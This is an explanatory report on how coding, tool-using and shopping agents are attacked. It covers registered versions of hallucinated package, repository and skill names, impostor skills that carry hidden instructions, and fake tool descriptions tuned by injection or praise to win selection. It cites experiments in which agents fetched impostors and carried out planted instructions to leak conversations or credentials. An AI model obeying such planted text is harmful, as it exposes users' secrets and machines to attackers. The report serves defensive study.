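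Attackers have also published packages in bulk under names that a model might plausibly invent. The security company Koi Security uncovered a campaign called PhantomRaven, which began in August 2025 and put 126 credential-stealing packages on npm, where they were installed more than 86,000 times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*, the attackers chose names to exploit model hallucinations. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages with similarly plausible names, all published within 48 hours. It is hard to say how many victims were following a model's suggestion, because plausible names also fool people and installation counts include automatic downloads by security scanners.

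The best-documented case of agents trying to install an invented package is react-codeshift. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, traced the name to a batch of 47 agent skills that a language model had written and somebody had uploaded to GitHub in October 2025. At least two of the skills contained instructions to download and run the package. Other users copied the skills, mostly unchanged, until the instruction was in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automatic copying and scanning, and then one to four a day for the next five days, when an unused package would have had none.

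Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents carrying out the skills' instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether an agent ran the command or a person pasted it in. Either way, the model only had to make the mistake once, because even an agent with perfect knowledge of npm could then have tried to install the package by following a skill's instructions.

### Why new projects are the easiest to get wrong

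With PyPI, a model only has to produce the package's name. Packages in the programming language Go are usually identified by a web address that includes the owner, so the model has more to get wrong. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that the tested models hallucinated more than half of the GitHub addresses they generated for Go packages.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied how often models get the owner wrong when a user names only the project. They chose ten projects created in 2025 that were popular on GitHub at the time, and five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each project, 100 times per model and project, for a total of 9,000 queries. The models had no search tool, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

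The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries about the recent projects and 0.9% of queries about the old ones. For 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, none of the 100 answers was right.

The main reason is the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. A model can't have learned who owns a project that didn't exist yet. Spira and colleagues report that each model got only projects older than its own cutoff right. The oldest of the ten recent projects, ui-tars-desktop from January 2025, fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 always named its owner correctly and GPT-5.2 nearly always did, while the other four models never did.

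Fame probably contributes as well. Each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a project's age from that of how often people write about it. A project that has just become popular is convenient for an attacker because it attracts many requests before models have learned who owns it.

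A wrong answer is more dangerous when it names an account that an attacker could register. In 27% of queries about recent projects, the model named an owner that didn't exist on GitHub. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project. Most of the other wrong answers named a real but unrelated account, which an outsider can't take over, or a placeholder such as "username", which leads nowhere.

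### Why the errors repeat across models

For two of the ten projects, all six models produced the same unregistered owner name, which made up about a third of the 600 answers for each project. An attacker who registered one of these names, which is free, would have received about a third of the requests for that project.

Spira and colleagues attribute this agreement to biases that the models share. A model that has not seen a project before can only guess its name from the words in the request and general naming patterns, and models trained on similar text learn similar patterns. Churilov gives much the same explanation for the package names that all five models invented, adding that tutorials sometimes refer to a package by an informal name, which every company's model then learns.

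Models still rarely agreed, and only 18 of the 1,616 different answers were both open to registration and given by at least two models. Models also varied in consistency. Some gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, while others gave as many as 91 different names in 100 answers. How useful a registered name is to an attacker therefore depends on which models people use, unless it is one of the few names that several models share.

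### From fetching the impostor to following its instructions

An attacker gains control of the computer only if the agent both downloads the wrong project and acts on its contents, usually a prompt injection or a harmful program that looks like part of the normal setup. Spira and colleagues tested the two stages separately. They first put a harmless copy of librepods under the wrong owner name that models most often produced, and counted how often coding assistants fetched it. Then they added hostile instructions to the downloaded files on their own test machine and counted how often the assistants carried them out.

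In most of the tests, the instructions led the assistant to run a script that collected passwords and access keys, which the researchers had faked. In the others, the instructions were to misuse the assistant's own tools, for instance by sending a summary of the conversation to an outside address. The table gives the results out of 20 trials for each combination.

| Assistant and model | Aim of the instructions | Fetched the impostor | Fetched it and carried out the instructions |
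|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | Run a script | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse tools | 7 | 4 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run a script | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5, Gemini 2.5 | Run a script | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse tools | 10 | 7 |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run a script | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run a script | 7 | 7 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | Run a script | 11 | 9 |

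Assistants that fetched the impostor more often didn't necessarily follow its instructions more often. Cursor CLI fetched it in 17 trials but carried out its instructions in only six, while Copilot Chat fetched it in seven and followed its instructions every time. These results are not enough to rank the assistants, because there were only 20 trials per assistant and all of them used the same project. A result of 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%.

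Some assistants, including Gemini CLI and Cline, read the project's introductory file as soon as they copied the project, so a single request from the user could set off the whole attack. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read it only after an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the program. According to Spira and colleagues, no assistant refused because of what the instructions said, even when the files were obviously written for AI agents. The researchers did not build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but they warn that an attacker could use one registered name to create one.

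### Wrong names for agent skills

The mistake is different with agent skills, because the user often gives the full title and the agent turns it into the wrong identifier. Spira and colleagues studied this on ClawHub, the official registry for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Each skill has a title for people and a separate short identifier for installation, which can be quite different from the title. The skill titled "Google Calendar", for example, has the identifier gcalcli-calendar. An agent that builds an identifier from the title will often produce one that nobody has registered.

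Agents also dropped words from names. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install the second-most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, it never chose the right one in 40 attempts with four different models. In 38 of them, it left out the same word and produced the same unregistered identifier. The researchers blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the agent reads with every request and which repeats the word so often that models seem to treat it as filler. A later training cutoff would not fix this, since the error comes from the instructions rather than from missing knowledge.

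In tests of 14 skills, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts and the right one in the other 13. The researchers had picked skills whose names contained a word that the agent was likely to drop, or whose titles didn't match their identifiers, so this is not the error rate for a typical skill. They made only ten attempts per skill because they ran each attempt by hand.

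For the second stage, Spira and colleagues installed a hostile skill privately on their own machine and asked the agent to use it. They tested five combinations of assistant and model, ten times each. The agents leaked the conversation in all 50 trials, and in 44 of another 50 they ran hidden code that gave an attacker control of the command line. All six failures involved OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that read the skill's scripts in full before running them, and it sometimes refused. In these trials, fetching occurred in 8 to 10 attempts out of 10. Spira and colleagues did not observe complete attacks from start to finish, but estimated their success by multiplying the fetching rate by the rate at which the installed skill worked. This gave 96% for leaking conversations and 84% for taking control.

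Few of the companies saw the problem as theirs to fix. GitHub told the researchers that letting people register available names was expected behaviour, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that reports about model errors fell outside their security reward programmes. OpenClaw considered users responsible for installing only trustworthy skills. ClawHub was more receptive. It said its security checks might block a malicious skill even if the name was free, but it was considering reserving high-risk names and making agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

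### Looking a name up before acting

The simplest precaution is to check whether a name exists before installing it, but as Spracklen and colleagues noted in 2024, an attacker's package passes this check because the attacker has registered the name. Based on Churilov's figures, the check would stop about 99% of invented package names today, but nobody has registered those names, so trying to install them would fail harmlessly anyway.

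Even without an attacker, a guessed name can belong to a real package that isn't the one the user wants. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that researchers had listed as typical of those models invent and found all of them on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and has not changed since 2012. The user needs "tabula-py". Raj and Sahu therefore follow the existence check with a program that looks for suspicious features in the package's name and registry record.

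Models invent fewer package names when given relevant information before answering than when relying on memory, but they still invent many. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieving such information reduced the average share of invented Python packages across the tested models from 24.7% to 11.5%.

A web search had a much larger effect on GitHub addresses. Spira and colleagues asked Cursor CLI to clone five projects, using three models and up to nine wordings of the request. The agent produced a usable address in 1,381 runs. It had searched the web first in 939 of them, and 6.6% of those addresses were wrong. Of the 442 addresses it gave without searching, 99.1% were wrong.

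The overall error rate depends on how often the agent searches:

**overall error = share of runs with a search × 6.6% + share without a search × 99.1%**

The agent searched in 68% of runs. It erred in 6.6% of those runs and in 99.1% of the others, so its overall error rate was about 36% (0.68 × 6.6% + 0.32 × 99.1%). If it searched in 95% of runs and the two error rates stayed the same, its overall error rate would be about 11% (0.95 × 6.6% + 0.05 × 99.1%). More than two-fifths of the remaining errors would come from the 5% of runs without a search.

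The error rates might change, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign when the agent would search. The model, the project and the wording all influenced whether it searched, and each could also affect accuracy. Agents may have searched more often for projects that were easy to find, in which case forcing them to search for the rest would help less. Gemini CLI searched much less often, and about 12% of the addresses it gave after a search were wrong.

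There is still good reason to think searching itself helps. When told to "clone librepods", Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was wrong every time, but when asked what the clone command for librepods was, it always searched and was always right. The model and the project were the same, and it's hard to see how the wording could have improved the answer except by prompting a search.

Search failed most clearly when two projects had the same name. When told to clone antigravity-manager, Gemini 3 Flash searched in every run but chose the wrong repository in 55% of them. Asking a question instead worked well for most projects, but for this one all three models were wrong about half the time. A search could find a project called antigravity-manager, but the models couldn't tell from the name alone which one the user meant.

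An attacker can create the same confusion on purpose. The researchers had not published impostors for the Cursor CLI search tests, so the 6.6% error rate applies to a web without them. In their ClawHub experiments, however, they registered impostors with English names for three skills with Chinese documentation, then searched the registry for the skills' English titles. The impostor came first each time, with a score more than twice that of the next result, and the genuine skill was not in the top ten.

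## How can a lookalike tool win an agent's choice?

When a user asks an agent to add three people to a customer database without naming a tool, an attacker can get a fake database tool chosen by giving it a description the agent prefers to those of the genuine tools. The fake tool can have its own name, because the attack doesn't depend on anyone getting a name wrong.

### From a request to a chosen tool

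*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that MCP and the other common ways of connecting tools to an agent show its model only each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, so the model normally doesn't see the tool's code. If the agent has few tools, its software gives the model all of these definitions along with the user's request. According to *Choosing a model*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, the definitions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message, which places a stranger's description alongside instructions from the agent's own developer.

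This works badly with hundreds of tools. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says that the definitions for a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens, and that Claude becomes much worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. Agents with large collections therefore search first and load the full definitions of only the few best matches. Anthropic's version loads at most five by default.

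A fake has to get through the search and then win the comparison, and both depend mostly on its description. Neither step checks whether the description is true. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for instance, lets developers declare that a tool only reads data and never changes it, and they can do so even for a tool that secretly copies the customer database. According to a post on the official MCP blog (2026), such declarations are only hints, and programs must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

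Long descriptions that encourage an agent to use a tool also look normal. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences about each tool, including when to use it. This helps honest developers, but the maker of a fake tool can use the same space to argue for choosing it.

### What an indifferent agent would choose

Suppose an attacker copies a genuine tool's description word for word. The agent has no reason to prefer either tool, so the copy should get about half of the requests without any clever wording. For an agent that is indifferent among the tools that fit a request:

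**chance of choosing a fake = fakes ÷ (fakes + genuine tools that fit the request)**

If an agent chose at random among the tools that fit the task, one fake would win 50% of the time against one genuine tool and 25% against three, while three fakes would together win 75% of the time against one genuine tool. Unrelated tools don't count. If a list of ten contains one fake, one genuine tool and eight tools for email or weather, the fake's win rate should still be compared with 50%, not 10%.

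However, unrelated tools cause some mistakes. When Dai and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, ten tools and no fakes, it picked the right one for 81.7% of requests. With 40 tools, it picked the right one for 62.5%. If the list of ten included a word-for-word copy of the right tool, the model would pick the copy for roughly half of the 81.7%, or 41% of requests, so 50% is a slightly demanding standard for a fake to beat.

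The order in which tools are listed also affects an agent's choice, even when the tools are otherwise almost identical. Faghih and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two tools that differed only by a number in their names. It correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, never used the tool listed second. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small versions of GPT-5.4 also favoured the tool listed first, by about 72 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21% of trials. A tool chosen 50% of the time on average may therefore be chosen almost always in one position and almost never in the other. Both studies ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out this effect. An agent that lists its search results by relevance would not do this, so a fake that closely matches the request might gain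 from its position as well as from appearing on the list.

### Commands in the description

The crudest way to win is to put an instruction to the agent in the tool's description, a form of prompt injection. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, developed an automated version called ToolHijacker. Their attacker knows which task to target, such as checking the weather, but nothing about the victim's model, search program or other tools. The attacker therefore builds stand-ins for these and tests descriptions on them.

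ToolHijacker's tool descriptions have two parts. The first resembles likely user requests, so that the search returns the tool. The second is meant to make the agent choose the tool, and a language model rewrites it until the stand-in agent does.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two public collections, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They chose seven tasks for each collection and phrased each task in 100 ways. GPT-4o picked the fake for 96.43% of requests on MetaTool and 85.14% on ToolBench. The lowest rate for any of the eight models was 77.57%. On ToolBench, a single fake appeared in the top five search results for 95% of requests.

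Choosing at random among suitable tools can't explain these rates. Each MetaTool task had four or five suitable genuine tools, and the model saw five candidates at a time, so an agent with no preference would have picked the fake for about 20% of requests.

The researchers also tested the description with each part removed in turn, using GPT-4o and one MetaTool task. With both parts, the search always returned the fake and the model chose it 99% of the time. Without the part meant to get the fake selected, the search still always returned it, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. That is well below 20%, so the rest of the description was less attractive to the model than the genuine tools' descriptions. Without the part written for the search, the fake appeared in 65% of searches and the model chose it in 63%, which is nearly every time it appeared. This also explains why older attacks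 that consist of a bare command did badly. One succeeded for only 4.14% of MetaTool requests, mostly because the search rarely returned it.

It isn't clear that the models treated the successful text as an order. Shi and colleagues repeated the test with models that other researchers had trained to ignore instructions in outside material, and these models still chose the fake for 87% to almost 100% of requests. The researchers attribute this to ToolHijacker's descriptions staying close to the task and containing no jarring instructions. Dai and colleagues think the descriptions are more conspicuous, and people in their study found them much more suspicious than genuine ones. Both groups could be right if models respond to the text as they would to a strong recommendation, in which case an attacker might not need a command.

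### Praise and other persuasion

Faghih and colleagues tested how much ordinary sales language in a tool's description affects a model's choice. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could answer it, and added a second tool with the same inputs but an edited description. The two tools did the same thing, so only the edit and the order could affect the choice. Each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows the edited tool's share of correct uses, which would be 50% if the edit had no effect.

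| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the edits combined | 92% | 92% |
| Claim to be the most effective tool, plus a request for frequent use | 88% | 89% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 81% | 64% |
| Claim that a well-known AI company trusts the tool | 57% | 51% |
| Longer description | 57% | 50% |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 56% | 50% |
| Example of how to use the tool | 53% | 61% |
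| Professional tone | 53% | 50% |
| Added translation | 50% | 48% |

Most of the edits did little better than chance, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. The large effects came from claiming that the tool was the best or, with GPT-4.1, that somebody maintained it. The second row combines the claim to be the best with a request for frequent use, but each also worked alone. GPT-4.1 gave a tool 82% of its correct uses when the description only claimed the tool was the most effective, and 75% when it only requested frequent use. A model cannot verify any of these claims from the description.

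Across ten models, the boast with the request won 81.8% to 7.3% against the original description. The figures don't add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a tool the wrong inputs or called none. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most susceptible, correctly using the boastful tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in 0.0%. More persuasion doesn't always help, since combining many edits worked much less well on o4-mini, winning by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

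Wang separated praise from information more strictly. The praise consisted of superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of good results, and Wang used a script to confirm that it contained no numbers or words describing what the tool could do. Each trial gave the agent two tools and one request, and Wang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. All four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. On three kinds of task that Wang held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A single superlative worked about as well as a checkable fact, such as a weather forecast's resolution.

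In a less controlled experiment, models chose from a list of five tools, so a random choice would pick each tool 20% of the time. Three models picked the tool with the sales pitch every time, wherever it appeared on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials. In tests with two tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured the sales pitch, but less than the other four models did.

Praise didn't always work when the description showed that the tool couldn't do the job. Neither GPT-5.4 model ever picked a praised tool that lacked the region or language the user needed. But when the tool's stated capacity was too small for the task, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a 300-megabyte file, with one tool limited to 5 megabytes and the other to 2 gigabytes. GPT-5.4-nano picked the 5-megabyte tool half the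 time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

These limits offer little protection from impostors, because the maker of a fake tool can claim that it covers every region and any file size. An honest seller can add praise too, but still has to state what the product can't do.

How much a fake gains from praising itself also depends on genuine developers writing plainly. Wang compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but nobody is ahead once everyone has done so. The tests by Faghih and colleagues are consistent with this. When a tool with the boast competed against one with the combined edits, the ten models split almost evenly, 36.8% to 38.3%. Genuine developers could therefore win back much of their share by boasting too, but the agent would be no better at telling which tool was genuine.

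### Wording found by search

An attacker can also automate the search for wording that a model favours. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many versions of a fake tool's name, description and list of inputs, then measured how often an agent chose each version and refined the most successful ones. Unlike ToolHijacker, this method doesn't rely on commands.

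In tests of ten simulated jobs, such as managing investments, agents using four different models called the fake tool in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, when the attacker knew the job and its usual tools. Without this knowledge, the rates were 83% for Gemma 3 and 77% for Llama 3.3, but only 39% for Qwen2.5-32B and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. The fakes also requested personal details as inputs, and the agents usually supplied them, even though the system prompt marked these details as private. Because the agents still completed most of the jobs, a user would have had little reason to notice the leak.

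These rates measure how often the agent called the fake, not how often it preferred the fake to a genuine tool that did the same thing, so 50% is the wrong baseline. The search also accounts for only part of these rates. When Mo and colleagues just asked a language model to write attractive text for the fake, agents called it in 72% to 90% of cases if the attacker knew the job. The search added between 4 and 12 percentage points.

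Dai and colleagues set their attacker a harder problem, which was to beat a particular genuine tool with a description that also looks harmless. They state it roughly as follows:

**choose d to maximise E_q[ 1{ M(q, D ∪ {d}) = d } ], subject to Δ(d, d₀) ≤ η**

Here d is the fake's description and d₀ is the genuine description it imitates. D contains the descriptions of all the other tools on the list, including the genuine one. M is the agent's choice for a request q, and 1{…} equals 1 if the agent picks the fake and 0 otherwise. E_q averages this over the different ways users might phrase the same task. Δ measures how much the two descriptions differ in meaning, and η is a small limit on that difference. The attacker looks for the description that gives the fake the highest average chance of being picked across these phrasings, while staying close in meaning to the genuine one.

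The researchers couldn't enforce the limit directly, so they instead told the model that rewrote the descriptions to keep perplexity low. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for any fluent prose, even if the meaning has changed. The method therefore makes descriptions sound natural but doesn't guarantee that they stay close to the original.

The search takes about four and a half minutes per tool, and most of the fake's success depends on it. With the full search, the agent picked the fake for 88.65% of requests. When Dai and colleagues replaced the search with repeated rephrasing that ignored the agent's choices, the rate fell to 40%, about what a word-for-word copy would get.

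The researchers also ran four older methods on the same tools. In each test, the list contained one genuine tool for the task, one fake and several unrelated tools, and Llama-3.3-70B made the choice. The first percentage in each cell is for TSABench, a collection that the researchers compiled from real MCP servers, and the second is for MetaTool.

| How the attacker wrote the description | 10 tools | 20 tools |
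|---|---|---|
| Tag marking the description as important | 48% / 45% | 38% / 36% |
| Advertising style | 43% / 45% | 34% / 38% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73% / 54% | 72% / 52% |
| ToolHijacker | 75% / 83% | 74% / 78% |
| Search by Dai and colleagues | 89% / 88% | 80% / 80% |

The tag and the advertising style did no better than 50% here, so these results don't show that either gave the fake an advantage. The Attractive Metadata Attack beat 50% clearly on TSABench but only narrowly on MetaTool. ToolHijacker and the new search beat 50% by a wide margin on both.

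The failure of the advertising style seems to contradict the large effects of praise found by Faghih and colleagues and by Wang. One likely reason is that this method deletes the most exaggerated phrases to avoid suspicion, and those may be the ones that work. The choice of model matters too. GPT-5 picked the tagged tool for 77% of requests on MetaTool but only 43% on TSABench.

### More rivals, more copies and other models

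A user may have several genuine tools for the same job. Dai and colleagues found that the agent picked their fake for 88.65% of requests when it competed with one genuine tool, 79.14% with two and 75.88% with three. An agent choosing at random would pick the fake 50%, 33% and 25% of the time, so the fake's lead over chance grew. The attacker can also add copies. With three fakes against one genuine tool, the agent picked a fake for 95.03% of requests. This was the highest of the four rates but the smallest lead over chance, because an agent choosing at random would pick a fake 75% of the time.

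If every failure is counted as a choice of a genuine tool, the agent was about 8 times as likely to pick a given fake as a given genuine tool when one fake faced one genuine tool, 9 times when one fake faced three genuine tools, and 6 times when three fakes faced one. The wording thus gave each fake a fairly similar advantage in all three tests, and most of the variation in the published rates comes from the number of competitors.

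In another test, the agent saw the genuine description and one fake from each of the five methods. It chose the fake from the new search 50.4% of the time, compared with about 17% if it had picked at random from the six.

The descriptions that Dai and colleagues tuned on Llama-3.3-70B also won on all four other models they tried, with an average rate of 81.91%. The highest rate was 92.13%, for GPT-5 on TSABench. With no fake on the list, GPT-5 picked the right tool for 91.06% of requests, so the fake captured about as many requests as the genuine tool would have received without it.

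GPT-5's greater ability didn't protect it and may even have helped the attacker, because when a model rarely picks an unrelated tool, more requests go to either the fake or the genuine one. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on TSABench without a fake. It chose the fake less often than GPT-5 there, but still for 75.18% of requests, far above 50%.

### What people notice

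A fake tool's description may also have to get past a user who must confirm the call. Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Each set contained one genuine description and one fake from each of the five methods.

| Description | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Tag marking it as important | 2.57 |
| ToolHijacker | 2.68 |
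| Attractive Metadata Attack | 3.81 |
| Advertising style | 3.90 |
| Search by Dai and colleagues | 4.00 |
| Genuine | 4.03 |

Participants found only the tagged descriptions and ToolHijacker's significantly more suspicious than the genuine ones. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a small difference for the others, but average ranks of 4.00 and 4.03 give little evidence of one. Automated detectors flagged at most a few percent of the descriptions from the new search.

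An attacker thus gives up little by dropping the command. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for agent skills in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*. They assumed that the user copies a ready-made prompt from a public collection, as many people do for complicated tasks, and that the attacker wrote both the prompt and a skill the user has installed. The prompt and the skill's description each look harmless, but they share details that make the skill seem the best match. Across eight models, this raised the skill's average selection rate from 15.2% to 63.5%. The 15.2% comes from a test without the manipulation, so it is a more reliable baseline than an assumed 50% or 25%.

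In a direct comparison, the hidden match got the skill chosen 73.5% of the time, and an open instruction to use the skill did so 83.3% of the time. Human reviewers blocked 91.4% of the open instructions but only 2.9% of the hidden matches. An attacker whose text must pass a reviewer would do better with the hidden match, but it works only on people who reuse the attacker's prompt.

### Getting onto the agent's list

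All of these rates apply only when the fake is among the tools the agent can choose. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a malicious tool to cause harm: a user installs it, an agent selects it, and its code does something malicious. The selection experiments mostly measure the second. If only one user in a thousand installs the fake, an 88.65% selection rate gives the attacker less than one success per thousand users' requests.

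A user may install a fake beside the genuine tool without meaning to. An MCP server can offer many tools, and Dai and colleagues note that connecting to the server installs all of them at once, so a user who wants one tool may also get another that competes with one the agent already has. If the user installs only the fake, the agent has no alternative, and the attacker needs no special wording to get it chosen.

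The lists in these experiments were also simpler than many real ones. Faghih and colleagues used two tools at a time, and Wang did the same in the main experiments. Dai and colleagues filled most of their longer lists with randomly chosen tools, so the agent usually had only one serious alternative to the fake. For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server on a public MCP platform and connected to it with Cline, an ordinary agent program. The agent chose their tool every time, but the researchers were simulating an attack rather than observing a real user find and install the tool.

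Many of the tested models are old. ToolHijacker's results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the only commercial model Mo and colleagues tested was GPT-4o-mini. More recent tests show that GPT-5, Qwen3.8-27B and the small GPT-5.4 models have the same weakness, but they don't establish how the largest current models would behave.

Installation is also becoming less of an obstacle for fakes as agents begin to find and install tools themselves. An agent searching a registry for a user reads descriptions to decide what to install, and later to decide what to call. The same wording could then help a fake at both steps, although the experiments on tool selection tested only the second.

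## Do shopping and browsing agents fall for fake products and stores?

A shopping agent has more information than an agent that picks a tool. Besides the seller's description, it usually sees a price, a star rating, the number of reviews and sometimes a marketplace badge. Whether it buys a fake depends on how well it chooses between offers and how well it notices false ones. An agent can be very good at choosing and still lose the user's money. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest well-reviewed headphones, and the agent might correctly pick the listing that fits best. If a fraudster invented that listing's price and reviews, the user pays and receives nothing.

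### What sways an agent between similar offers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop to measure agents' preferences. Each page showed eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and was told to pick a good product for a typical person.

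For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (a recommendation by the shop) and a warning that only a few items remained. This let them separate the effect of a badge or a position from the appeal of the product itself.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. They also favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the last two. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, moving it to the middle of the top row would make the model choose it about five times as often. Telling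 the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the agents got a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so it doesn't come from how the models read pictures.

A new version of a model can reverse such preferences. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one, and each product's share of purchases changed even though the shop was the same. Anyone who tunes a listing to one model, honestly or not, may have to retune it after an update.

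The agents also made plain mistakes. In some tests, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick one rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

Agents may do worse still when finding the facts takes effort. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in another simulated shop. The models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when the request was vague and inspecting a product's details carried an artificial penalty. Checking who runs a shop also takes extra steps, so an agent that tries to save steps could skip that too.

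### What a badge is worth

Allouah and colleagues summarised the choices with a conditional logit model, which economists use to study how people choose from a list. The model gives every product on the page a score:

**score = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal**

The researchers estimated a, b, c and the values of the positions and badges separately for each AI model. The scores then determine how likely the agent is to choose product j out of the eight:

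**P(j) = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all eight products**

Adding x to one product's score multiplies its odds by exp(x). The odds are the chance that the agent chooses the product divided by the chance that it doesn't.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.897 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds that the model chooses it by exp(1.897), or about 6.7. If the model would otherwise choose a certain mousepad 10% of the time, the badge raises the odds from 0.111 (0.10 ÷ 0.90) to 0.741, or a 42.6% chance.

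For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a is −2.190, so a higher price lowers the score. The badge offsets a price r times as high when 2.190 × ln(r) = 1.897, which gives r ≈ 2.4. A $20 mousepad could therefore cost about $48 with the badge and do as well as it did at $20 without it. The researchers tried to keep their price changes realistic, so the $48 figure may be an extrapolation, but the badge's effect is large either way.

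The next table shows how much more a product could cost without losing sales after gaining each advantage, based on the same calculation and the published coefficients for all three models.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
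| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Other researchers have found that human shoppers also favour products near the top of a page and respond to badges. The agents' sensitivity to price was close to estimates for people, too, with a 1% price rise reducing sales of a product with a small market share by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model. However, Allouah and colleagues didn't run their own shop with human customers, and the three models differ so much that most of them can't be close to human behaviour in every respect.

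### Which of these signals can an impostor fake?

Price is the easiest attribute for a fake store to manipulate. In the same model, halving a product's price multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 4.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 3.1 with the other two. A shop that never ships anything can list any price, because it doesn't have to fund discounts out of its profit as an honest seller does.

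How much a fraudster can fake depends on where the product appears. On a marketplace such as Amazon, the seller writes the description and can buy or invent reviews, but the marketplace awards the badges and ranks the products, so a fraudster would have to fool the marketplace first or pay for a better position. On their own websites, fraudsters control everything on the page, including the star rating, the number of reviews and any badge. The experiment doesn't show how much an agent would trust a badge on an unfamiliar website, because all eight products were in the same shop.

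Asking an agent to shop by price suits a bargain hunter on a reputable marketplace, but it can backfire because the seller controls the price. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and put price first, the agents relied much less on the "Overall Pick" badge, which the marketplace controls, and much more on price.

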